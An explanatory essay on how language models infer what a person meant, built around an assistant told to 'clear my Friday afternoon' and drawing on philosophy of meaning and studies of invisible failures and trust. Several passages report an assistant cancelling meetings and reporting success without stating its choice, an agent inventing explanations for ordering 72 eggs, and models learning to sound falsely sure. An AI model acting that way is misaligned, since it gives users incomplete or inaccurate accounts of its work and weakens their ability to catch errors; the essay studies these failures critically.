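# Checking a language model's reading of what a person meant

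## Intent, inferred intent and what counts as a match

A language model that carries out a request has to infer what the person wanted, because people seldom put all of it into words. For example, a manager might tell an AI assistant with access to her calendar, "Clear my Friday afternoon." She may want the assistant to move the afternoon's meetings to another day, cancel them, or keep them and accept no new ones. Each of these possible interpretations is a *reading* of the request. Her wording allows all three, though the third is less natural.

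The manager's *intent* is what she wanted to bring about by making the request or, if she had asked a question, what she wanted to find out. The *inferred intent* is the intent the model attributes to her, whether it states it or only acts on it. A *misreading* occurs when the two differ in a way she would care about.

Suppose she has a one-to-one with a member of her team at 1 pm on Friday and a client call at 2.30 pm. On Thursday, a colleague invites her to another meeting at 4 pm on Friday.

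| Reading | The one-to-one and the client call | The new invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meetings | Both take place on another day | Assistant declines |
| Cancel the meetings | Neither takes place | Assistant declines |
| Accept no new meetings | Both take place on Friday | Assistant declines |

All three readings require the same reply to the invitation, so a manager who saw only that reply could not tell which one the assistant had adopted.

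### What the words mean, what she meant, what she would endorse

An assistant that cancels both meetings has cleared the afternoon in the sense of emptying it, but what the manager meant by the words is a separate question. The philosopher Paul Grice gave a classic account of this kind of meaning in *Meaning* (1957). On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to have some effect on a hearer and intends the hearer's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. One of his examples is a policeman who wants to stop a car. Standing in its way can work even if the driver doesn't grasp what the policeman wants, but a wave depends on the driver grasping it, so the wave has a meaning in Grice's sense. The manager's request works like the wave, in that she counts on the assistant to move the meetings because it understands that she wants them moved.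 To ask what she meant is therefore to ask which effect she intended.

On this account, what a speaker means on one occasion can differ from the standard meaning of her words. A manager who says "clear" where most people would say "keep clear" means the third reading, even if her words point to the other two. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, credits Grice with separating what a sentence means, what a speaker said by uttering it on a given occasion, and what she meant by it. Knowing what the words refer to doesn't settle what the speaker meant either. The assistant can work out from context that "my" refers to this manager and "Friday" to the day after tomorrow, and still not know whether to move or to cancel.

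Grice also excluded from a speaker's meaning any aim that can be achieved without the listener recognising it. If the manager wants the afternoon free so that she can catch a train at 2.10, the train is no part of what she meant, because she can catch it without the assistant knowing about it. Intent is somewhat wider than speaker meaning, because it includes things people want from a result but never try to communicate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells them in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to attend to a person's "immediate desires", "final goals" and "background desiderata", the last being implicit standards that she might not mention even if asked to spell out her goals. For the manager, these would be the free afternoon, the train and perhaps a courteous note to the client. The final goal is useful to the assistant mainly as a guide to what she meant, since a train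 at 2.10 all but rules out the reading on which the client call stays where it is.

What she would endorse on seeing the result can differ from both what she said and what she meant. Suppose she meant "move them", and the assistant moves the client call to 8 am on Monday, the only slot that everyone has free. The assistant has done what she meant, but when she sees her Monday she wishes she had not asked. Or suppose the assistant cancels everything, which fits her words but not her meaning. She may be sincerely delighted when she sees how much lighter the following week has become, even though the assistant misread her.

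Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, contains a related but more demanding idea. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, describes an agent that does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". A later review, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), lists that goal alongside two simpler ones, doing what I instruct and doing what I intend, and warns that an intention may itself be irrational or misinformed. Endorsement in the calendar example requires less than full rationality, since the manager only has to look at what happened.

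An assistant that aims straight at endorsement has to predict the person's reaction and act on that prediction instead of her request, even though a result she is glad of is arguably the point of asking. If it leaves the client call on Friday because it predicts that she would regret moving it, it has overruled her. Neither of the large developers whose rules are public goes that far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how its models should behave, tells models to consider the underlying intent of an instruction but never to pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". Anthropic likewise warns its models against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. As an example of the right balance, it says that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay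 probably does not want new content.

### How a language model comes to infer intent

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. Requests in such writing tend to come with replies, complaints and thanks, so the model learns what people who write "clear my afternoon" usually want. Developers then train it further on conversations in which, as OpenAI describes it, the model plays only one participant, the assistant. Part of this later training is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or score answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely.

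Neither step gives the model access to the speaker's mind. The writing records what other people said and did. The ratings record what raters thought of the answers. Raters often judge replies to requests that someone else wrote, and they have to interpret a request before they can judge the reply. The rating does not record that interpretation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that RLHF treats all feedback the same, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

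A human assistant cannot see into the manager's mind either, but the human and the model have different information to go on. In *Intent Formalization*, an article about AI-written software, Lahiri (2026) writes that a human developer resolves an ambiguous request through domain knowledge and conversation, while a language model resolves it by statistical pattern-matching against its training data, without grounding in the particular user's intent. This contrast is too strong for an AI assistant that can read the manager's mail, find the train ticket and ask her a question, but it is fair when the model has only the request. The model then falls back on what people usually mean. OpenAI makes this a policy by telling its assistant to generally assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", which spares them trivial questions. People do much the same. Grice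 observed that we assume a speaker intends what her words normally convey unless we have a good reason to accept that she meant something else.

Such a default is an *approximation*, an inference that gives the right result in usual cases but doesn't track what the person meant in unusual ones. It works for most managers but fails for one who says "clear" to mean "keep clear", and the assistant's reply may look the same when it fails.

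Models pick up more than the literal wording of a message, and some of the evidence for this comes from their internal activity. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages ended with the same words, but an earlier clause signalled that the sender wanted either recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier given only the model's internal activity just before it replies, to tell the two apart. On phrasings not used to train it, the probe reached an accuracy of 1.00 in all six small open models, while in the main test a classifier that counted words did no better than chance. Accuracy was nearly the same (0.99) in versions of two of the models that had been trained only to predict text, before any training as assistants. When the clue was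 indirect, such as whether the item was a present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio, the probe's accuracy was 0.87 to 0.95, but the word-counting classifier also beat chance, at 0.65.

In their replies, however, three of the six models respected the wish for recognition in only 57 to 65 per cent of cases and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. So a model can detect a cue about intent without acting on it, and the reading it acts on is the one that affects the person. The study is a single-author preprint and rests mainly on one two-way contrast. A more important limit here is that Kwon wrote the intent into each message, so there was no sender who could have meant something else. The result shows that these models detect what a message signals, as training on text should lead them to do, but not how often that differs from what a sender means. Whether detecting the signal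 counts as understanding the sender depends on how one defines understanding.

### A match relative to a purpose

No inferred intent agrees with a person's intent in every detail, and it doesn't have to. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that understanding can never be perfect, and that people talk until both sides believe the hearer has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". For example, someone giving directions to a lost driver needs the driver to get the street name exactly right, but not the rest.

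By the same standard, *two readings match if they agree on everything the person cares about*. A result can settle many questions, such as whether the client call takes place, on which day, who gets a message and what colour the calendar entry has. Let *D* be the set of those questions on which the person, given her purpose, has a preference. Readings *r* and *s* match if and only if they give the same answer to every question in *D*.

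*D* depends on the case as much as on the person. When the calendar includes a client call, the difference between moving and cancelling matters a great deal to the manager. If the two meetings were instead optional webinars that she could watch whenever she liked, she wouldn't care whether the assistant rescheduled or deleted them, so those two readings would match. The third reading would still match neither if she had a train to catch, because it would leave her with webinars at 1 pm and 2.30 pm.

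So more than one result will usually satisfy an intent. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) defines the user's intent in a programming request as a set of acceptable programs, and a program is correct if and only if it belongs to the set. The manager's intent is likewise a set of acceptable calendars. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a related idea. It has a model list up to five interpretations of an ambiguous question and answer each, with the instruction that different interpretations "should lead to meaningfully different answers". The model judges which differences are meaningful, but under the definition above that judgment belongs to the person, so a match is hard to establish without her.

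*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, sorts the details a request leaves open by the state of the person's own wishes. Sometimes any reasonable choice will do, as when the manager does not mind whether the one-to-one is on Monday or Tuesday. Sometimes she has a definite preference but has not stated it, for instance that the client call must not move. And sometimes she has not made up her mind but would accept some options and reject others if she saw them, as with a late lunch that may or may not count as "afternoon". An *underspecified request* leaves open a choice on which the person has a preference, so the manager's request is underspecified because of the client call, not the day of the one-to-one. The lunch is harder to classify because she forms a preference only when someone shows her the options, and until then there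 is little for an inferred intent to match. Some doubt that there is always a fact about what a person meant, and even Grice allowed that a speaker who explains herself afterwards is occasionally deciding what she meant rather than remembering it.

### Checking the result and checking the reading

Suppose the assistant turns the request into a written instruction to cancel every event between noon and 6 pm on Friday. It follows the instruction, checks the calendar, finds no events and reports success. The report is true, but if the manager wanted the meetings moved, it is worthless to her, and checking the calendar again will not reveal the mistake.

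The assistant has checked the result against its own understanding of the request, but nobody has checked that understanding against the user's intent. OpenAI similarly separates execution errors, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine after understanding the question, from misunderstandings of the task, such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In software, a computer can check a program against a *specification*, a precise and checkable statement of what the program's result must satisfy. But as Lahiri points out, only the user can judge whether the specification matches her intent, because that intent exists only in her head.

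Studying the request more carefully does not solve this problem. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* argues that if the missing part of the intent were in the text, it should already be in the specification. Whatever the specification lacks is therefore probably missing from the text too, and comparing the two will not reveal it. The missing information has to come from outside the text, whether from the manager herself or from records of what she did on earlier Fridays.

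Anyone who relies on an assistant also has to distinguish whether the model usually understands what people mean from whether it understood a particular request. Developers mostly work on the first question. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), for instance, presents a suite of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the company's rules in general. A good score on such a test is useful, but it is limited evidence about any single request. If an assistant reads 95 in 100 requests like the manager's correctly, she still does not know whether hers is among the other five, and if she uses "clear" in an unusual way, a misreading is more likely than the average suggests. Handling one Friday well also shows little about the model, which may have guessed what most people want for someone who happened to want the same thing.

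You can test how well a model infers intent in general by varying the wording and context of many requests and comparing its readings with what the people are known to have wanted. For a particular request, you can check the model's reading by consulting the person's records, asking them before acting, repeating the interpretation back to them, trying it on cases where the possible readings give different results, and comparing an agent's actions with what the person authorised.

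## How a misreading passes for understanding

Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant, "Clear my Friday afternoon." She wants her meetings moved, but the assistant thinks she wants them cancelled. It cancels the one-to-one and the client call, emails both people and replies, "Done! Your Friday afternoon is clear, and I've let everyone know." She thanks the assistant. On Monday she looks for the new time of the client call and finds that the assistant never rescheduled it.

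Every word of the reply was true. The mistake began when the assistant settled on one reading, which a model can do without listing the others. It then described the result as fluently as if it had understood her, because a model's fluency comes from its training on text and doesn't depend on whether its inference was right. "Clear" was as ambiguous in the reply as in the request, so she took it the way she had meant it. The reply didn't mention that the assistant had made a choice, and she had thought of only one reading, so nothing prompted her to look for another. She could judge the reply only by its wording, which would have been the same if the assistant had moved the meetings.

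A small change at any of these points would probably have exposed the mistake. If the reply had said "I've cancelled your call with the client", she would have noticed right away.

Training may discourage models from volunteering such details. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that the raters whose preferences shape a model tend to favour confident, complete answers over ones that admit uncertainty, so the model learns to sound sure. In one of his examples, a model with no access to shipping records tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples and earlier studies, and DeVilling did not compare models trained with and without such ratings.

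### How often users give no sign

In an *invisible failure*, a conversation goes wrong but the user gives no overt sign of objecting. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such failures in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in return for letting their chats be released without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable chats, drew 100,000 English conversations at random from the rest, and had AI models tag them.

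The models tagged 62,557 of the conversations as failures. Of these, 49,368 (79 per cent) were invisible. Another 7,632 (12 per cent) were visible, meaning that the user complained, corrected the AI or repeated the request. The other 5,557 (9 per cent) were mixed, because the user objected to some problems but missed others. A developer who relied on complaints to find failures would miss most of them.

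Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. The closest to a misreading is the *silent mismatch*, in which the AI "addresses a different goal than the user intended" but answers plausibly enough that neither side flags the problem. The other two common types are the walkaway, in which the user leaves with the goal unresolved, and the confidence trap, in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the AI gave with complete certainty. Each of these three types occurred in more conversations than all the visible failures combined, although one conversation can belong to several types.

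Silent mismatches were especially common in creative writing, while visible failures were concentrated in software development. That makes sense, because a program that does the wrong thing often fails when someone runs it, but nothing visibly fails when a poem has the wrong mood. The contrast between subjects is weaker in the raw proportions than in the statistic that Potts and Sudhof emphasise, which can exaggerate rare combinations.

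The tagging is open to doubt. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a user's frustration. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what type. In a trial on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 per cent of the failure labels when both worked from these reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to 0.62 when they read the conversations instead. For the silent mismatch, it fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Potts and Sudhof chose the reports because they produced more agreement, but two readers of the same summary will tend to agree whether or not the summary is accurate. The lower scores are arguably a better guide to how hard it is to tell that an AI has missed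 someone's goal.

No one asked the users what they had wanted, either. The tagging models inferred it from the same text ChatGPT had, so where that text left the intent unclear, their inferences were guesses too. A tagger given only the manager's request, the cheerful reply and her thanks would probably record a success. In other conversations, a tagger may have recorded a mismatch when the user was content, so the count could be too high or too low.

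The 79 per cent also depends on the length of the conversations. In 63 per cent of the sample, the user sent a single message, so any failure was almost by definition invisible, because the user never wrote again to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50 per cent. Even that share can include failures the user noticed, because a person who sees that the answer is useless and closes the window gives no more sign of it than a person who mistakes the misreading for understanding.

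The original answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate dropped from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent for the new ones. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user was there to react to the new answers, so this finding adds little.

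The signals behind the labels are more informative about misreadings. With Sonnet 4.6, the share of answers containing a silent assumption fell from 15.8 to 10.0 per cent, and the share that went ahead without clarifying the request fell from 39.5 to 21.7 per cent. Off-topic drift disappeared. Unstated guesses about what the user wanted seem to have declined more slowly than some cruder faults. These figures are rough because the taggers agreed only weakly on both signals (kappa of about 0.2), and some of the models tagged their own answers.

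### Length, layout and stated reasons

People who present their work carefully have often done it carefully, so it is reasonable to give their presentation some weight. Presentation is a poorer guide to the quality of a language model's work, because the model can produce the same presentation with very little effort.

The clearest evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024), which compared people's confidence in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with the model's own confidence. People who saw the model's default explanations tended to overestimate how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

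A confident tone has a similar effect, at least when the speaker is human. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) cites a mock-trial study in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and expert. In a later study, people trusted a confident eyewitness over a cautious one describing the same accident. They began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience.

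There is less evidence about layout. A search found no experiments that change the headings or lists in an answer while keeping its content fixed. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, which compares 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact (a finished product such as a document or a piece of code) with 8,621 in which it didn't. Users in the artifact conversations were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. The first difference matters most here, because pointing out missing context is one way to catch a misreading.

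Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* cautions that these are correlations and reports that users in the artifact conversations clarified their goals 14.7 points more often. People who explain themselves well at the start may have less to correct later, and someone who receives a program can check it by running it outside the conversation. The data are consistent with polish making people less careful, but they do not establish it, and they cannot separate the effect of layout from the other differences between a finished document and a chat reply.

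There is better reason to doubt that layout reflects care. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) stripped answers of everything except formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, and found that each model had a distinctive style. ChatGPT tended to put the key points of its lists in bold, while Claude used plainer lists. A bold heading may therefore be better evidence of which model wrote the answer than of how well it understood the question.

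Developers sometimes impose a stricter structure by giving the model a *schema*, a template of named fields that every output must fill, and using software to reject any output that doesn't conform. If the schema includes a field for the user's goal, the output will always contain one, but the software checks only that the field holds text. For the manager's request, the model might write "Free up Friday afternoon", which is true whether the manager wants the meetings moved or cancelled. It might also write "Cancel all Friday afternoon meetings", which is specific but wrong. A required field can make matters worse if it leaves no way to record that the goal is unclear, because the model then has to enter a guess as if it were a fact.

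The field can still be useful, because the manager can spot a wrong goal more easily when the model writes it down than when the model just acts on it. This helps only if she sees the entry and it is specific enough for her to disagree with.

Citations and reasons look more like evidence than headings do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), citations significantly raised people's reported trust in a chatbot's answer. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding, then judged the same pairs again with an explanation added. Their trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Naming the sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. When the question was subjective, people largely ignored the sources. A citation supports a claim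 about the world and doesn't show that the assistant understood the request. For example, an assistant can cite an excellent guide to rescheduling meetings when the manager wanted to keep hers at their current times.

A model's account of its own reasons is not reliable evidence of understanding either. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested models on two technical tasks. When choosing settings for the software that turns source code into a runnable program, the models often succeeded but gave a wrong explanation of why their choice worked. When choosing settings for training a machine-learning system, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their success rate in acting was 31 points higher than in explaining on the first task and 30 points lower on the second, a 61-point swing (confidence interval 33 to 91). Their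 explanations were coherent on both tasks. Two tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim, but they are enough to show that a model's explanation can be coherent and still be wrong.

Landymore (2026) reports an anecdotal example in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. The investor Matt Smith gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list and ended up with 72 eggs. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart he checked out and could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent conceded that it had added them "without any reason".

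The suggestion about the photo was a sensible guess at what might have gone wrong. Smith would probably have believed it if the list had included eggs, and he could reject it only because he had the list. The agent's final explanation deserves no more trust than its first, since it too came after the event and in response to pressure from Smith. The only evidence for the story is a screenshot he posted, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

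### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people become wary of an assistant that has misled them several times on questions of fact and reasoning. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and got 49 per cent right on average. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

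On the first four questions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to the model's answer. In a second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure but never saw the correct answers.

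| Model's record on the first four questions | Students who switched on the fifth, with feedback | Students who switched on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The overall rates are high partly because the fifth question was the one the student was least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

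The third experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the last question, they chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the model and received feedback, 67 per cent switched if it had been right earlier and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. These last two figures do not differ significantly, so the model's record made no detectable difference without feedback, and the result doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

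Students adopted the model's answer more often after a conversation than when they saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer, so they were not simply deferring to anything a computer told them. The comparison covers the first four questions, which came without feedback, and only cases in which the model disagreed with the student. After a conversation, students adopted the model's answer 81 per cent of the time if it was true and 48 per cent if it was false. With only the message, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. The conversations made false answers more persuasive and true ones much more so, perhaps because they gave students who knew something about the subject an argument to assess. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

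Unlike a student facing a physics puzzle, a person who makes a request knows what she meant, so she should be able to reject a wrong reading as soon as she sees it. Until then, she is like the students without feedback. The manager discovers the misreading on Monday, but someone who asks for a summary of a report she will never read may never discover it, and each smooth reply will look to her like another success.

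Jones and colleagues also told the model to persuade, which ordinary assistants are not told to do. But they warned the students that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically, and many were persuaded anyway.

### Does plausibility replace evaluation?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the general problem *Epistemia*, a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The user feels that she knows something because she has a convincing answer, although nobody has judged whether to believe it.

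Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace Epistemia to the way language models work. They divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that a model lacks something essential at each. For instance, it receives text instead of perceiving a situation, and relies on correlations between words instead of reasoning about causes. They also argue that it can't notice when it is unsure and withhold judgment, as people can, so it has to produce an output. They conclude that Epistemia would persist even if every answer were accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. They add that better models make it more dangerous, since their answers are more convincing.

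Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject this explanation. They object that it compares a person with colleagues, records, instruments and institutions to a model without the tools and people that normally surround it. They argue that individuals also reason from mere correlations and misjudge their own confidence, and that much of their reliability comes from practices that catch such errors. On this view, what matters is the whole arrangement in which someone requests, interprets, checks and uses an answer.

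Their main example compares two ways a clinician might use the same general-purpose model. In one, she consults the model on its own. In the other, the model is part of a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visually separate from the model's own text and displays conflicts between sources, and she must verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record. The second setup gives her far better means of finding a mistake.

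Experiments support parts of both positions. The claim that models cannot track their own reliability is too strong. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came closer to the model's own. This would be very unlikely if the model's confidence carried no information about whether it was right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that a statistical signal is not self-monitoring in the human sense. They may be right, but designers can still use the signal to warn people.

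Their central claim is better supported. In the experiments without feedback, a long run of wrong answers did not make students any harder to persuade, as one would expect if they were accepting plausible answers without evaluating them. But on questions where they felt confident, the same students accepted true answers more readily than false ones. People seem to rely on plausibility mainly when they have little to check an answer against.

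The claim that the harm doesn't depend on error is harder to defend for readings of intent. If the manager wanted her meetings moved and the assistant moved them, she lost nothing that Friday by not checking. She did miss a chance to learn how the assistant interprets her, but that harms her only because the assistant might misread a later request.

The effect of feedback supports Cabitza and Colombo, since the same kind of model became much less persuasive after a run of errors once people could see the correct answers. Their own proposals have less support, because the clinician example is a thought experiment. Requiring her to countersign every claim guarantees a signature, but she may sign without reading, much as Smith seems to have checked out a cart without noticing the 72 eggs in it.

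### Displays that give the user something to check

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to state its assumptions. In the manager's case, it could write, "I assumed you wanted the meetings cancelled, not moved." This works only if the statement would be false on the other readings. She would have no reason to object to "I assumed you wanted a free afternoon", because it is true whether she wanted the meetings cancelled or moved. If she sees the assumption before the email to the client goes out, she can prevent the damage instead of having to repair it.

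A search found no experiment on whether users catch more misreadings when a model states its assumptions. Work by Jones and colleagues gives some indirect support, because people distinguished true answers from false ones better in a conversation, where they had reasons they could examine, than with a bare message. But the conversations also made false answers more persuasive, and people sometimes confirm a wrong restatement of their request.

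An assistant can also show the alternatives, for example with buttons labelled "Move both meetings", "Cancel both meetings" and "Keep both but accept no more". The manager then does not have to imagine a reading that had not occurred to her. The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people judged factual claims with different kinds of help. Most were overconfident when wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Contrastive explanations, which set out the case for and against a claim, produced lower confidence than retrieved passages did.

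However, the two-sided explanations lowered confidence in correct judgments as well as wrong ones. One-sided explanations also lowered both, so seeing the other side may not have been the cause. Losing deserved confidence would matter less for a request, because the manager can recognise the option she meant, while a person judging an unfamiliar claim may be left unsure of everything. But if the list of alternatives omits the reading she had in mind, she may pick the nearest one, and the model's poor guess may then look like her own decision.

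Marking guesses has the best experimental support of the three. The assistant might write, "I wasn't sure whether to cancel the client call or move it, so please check that one." When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's. The wording matters because, as DeVilling points out, a model can have accurate confidence scores and still mislead. If it is 70 per cent confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its confidence is well calibrated, but a user who reads all 50 as plain statements of fact has no warning about the 15 that are wrong.

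These experiments used questions with correct answers, and a model's confidence in its reading of what someone meant may behave differently. A model that goes by what most people mean may be confident and wrong about a manager who says "clear" when she means "keep clear", and it will not mark that guess as uncertain. Marks can show her where the model is uncertain, but she still has to check what the assistant did with the client call.

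## What evidence can show about what someone meant

On Monday, the manager tells the assistant that she meant for the client call to be moved, not cancelled. Most people would believe her, but suppose the assistant had to work out what she meant without her word, from her emails, her calendar and every request she has ever made. According to three well-known arguments, such evidence always fits more than one account of what a person means or wants.

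### Evidence that fits more than one meaning

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". He can test the translation by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when the speaker agrees. But the word might instead apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached rabbit parts, and the speaker would agree on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of its life and at some of its parts. Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces the passage in which Quine describes these alternatives.

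The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, which ought to show whether the word means a lasting animal or a passing stage of one. But he must first know which words in the language mean "is the same as". If the phrase he uses could equally mean "is a stage of the same animal as", a yes will fit both translations. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say or would say and still contradict each other. He also held that there would be no fact about which manual was right. This is *indeterminacy*, a stronger claim than *underdetermination*, where there is a fact but too little evidence to find it.

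Quine's argument is less of a problem for an assistant than it might seem, because his rival translations agree on everything the speaker would say, including whether she would object to a result. If someone asks for a gavagai for dinner, a rabbit will satisfy her whichever translation is right. The manager, by contrast, would object to a cancelled call but not to a moved one, so her reactions distinguish those two readings.

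Saul Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), involves a difference that people would notice. It uses an invented operation, *quus*, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines in two lines:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic says she should therefore answer 5 if she wants to keep using the word in the same way. Every sum she had done before fits both operations.

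The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists replies that Kripke considers and rejects, which a speaker might give to show that she meant plus rather than quus. She can say that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "count" a strange meaning too. She can say that she is disposed to give the sum, but some numbers are too long for her to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. She is also disposed to make certain mistakes, which are not part of what she means. A mental picture of addition would itself need interpreting. Plus is the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is any fact here. A better memory wouldn't help, because the sceptic already grants her complete knowledge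 of her past behaviour and her own mind.

Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but rules with the same structure are quite ordinary in an office. Suppose the manager has asked the assistant to clear five earlier Fridays that contained only internal meetings. The assistant moved the meetings, and she was happy. Her reaction fits the rule "move the meetings", but it also fits "move internal meetings and cancel external ones", which some managers might well want. The two rules first give different results on a Friday with a client call, which plays the same role as 68 + 57 in Kripke's example. The assistant can ask her about it, but Kripke's sceptic would still question whether her answer reports what "clear" meant all along or makes a new rule.

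Preferences raise the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from what she does. In their model, a *reward function*, *R*, scores each action in each situation by how much she wants to take it. A *planner*, *p*, turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Her *policy*, π, lists what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

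The observer knows π and has to recover both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, so more watching would add nothing. Even then, two opposite explanations of the manager's behaviour work equally well:

| Reward for moving the call | Reward for cancelling it | Planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Moves the call |
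| −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Moves the call |

In the top row, she wants the call to happen and acts sensibly. In the bottom row, she would rather cancel it and reliably does what she wants least. Her words don't rule out the bottom row either, because speaking is also an action, and someone who always defeated her own aims would ask for the opposite of what she wanted.

Nobody would believe the bottom row, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is at most slightly more complicated than the top one. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the top row into the bottom one takes two changes of sign, which add very little to the program. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

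Other absurd explanations are simple too. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so, and this one is barely longer than that program. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include facts like that.

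Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture, and all their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, one in which basic operations like changing a sign are short. But the problem of opposite wants doesn't depend on the conjecture. To resolve it, an observer has to make what they call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

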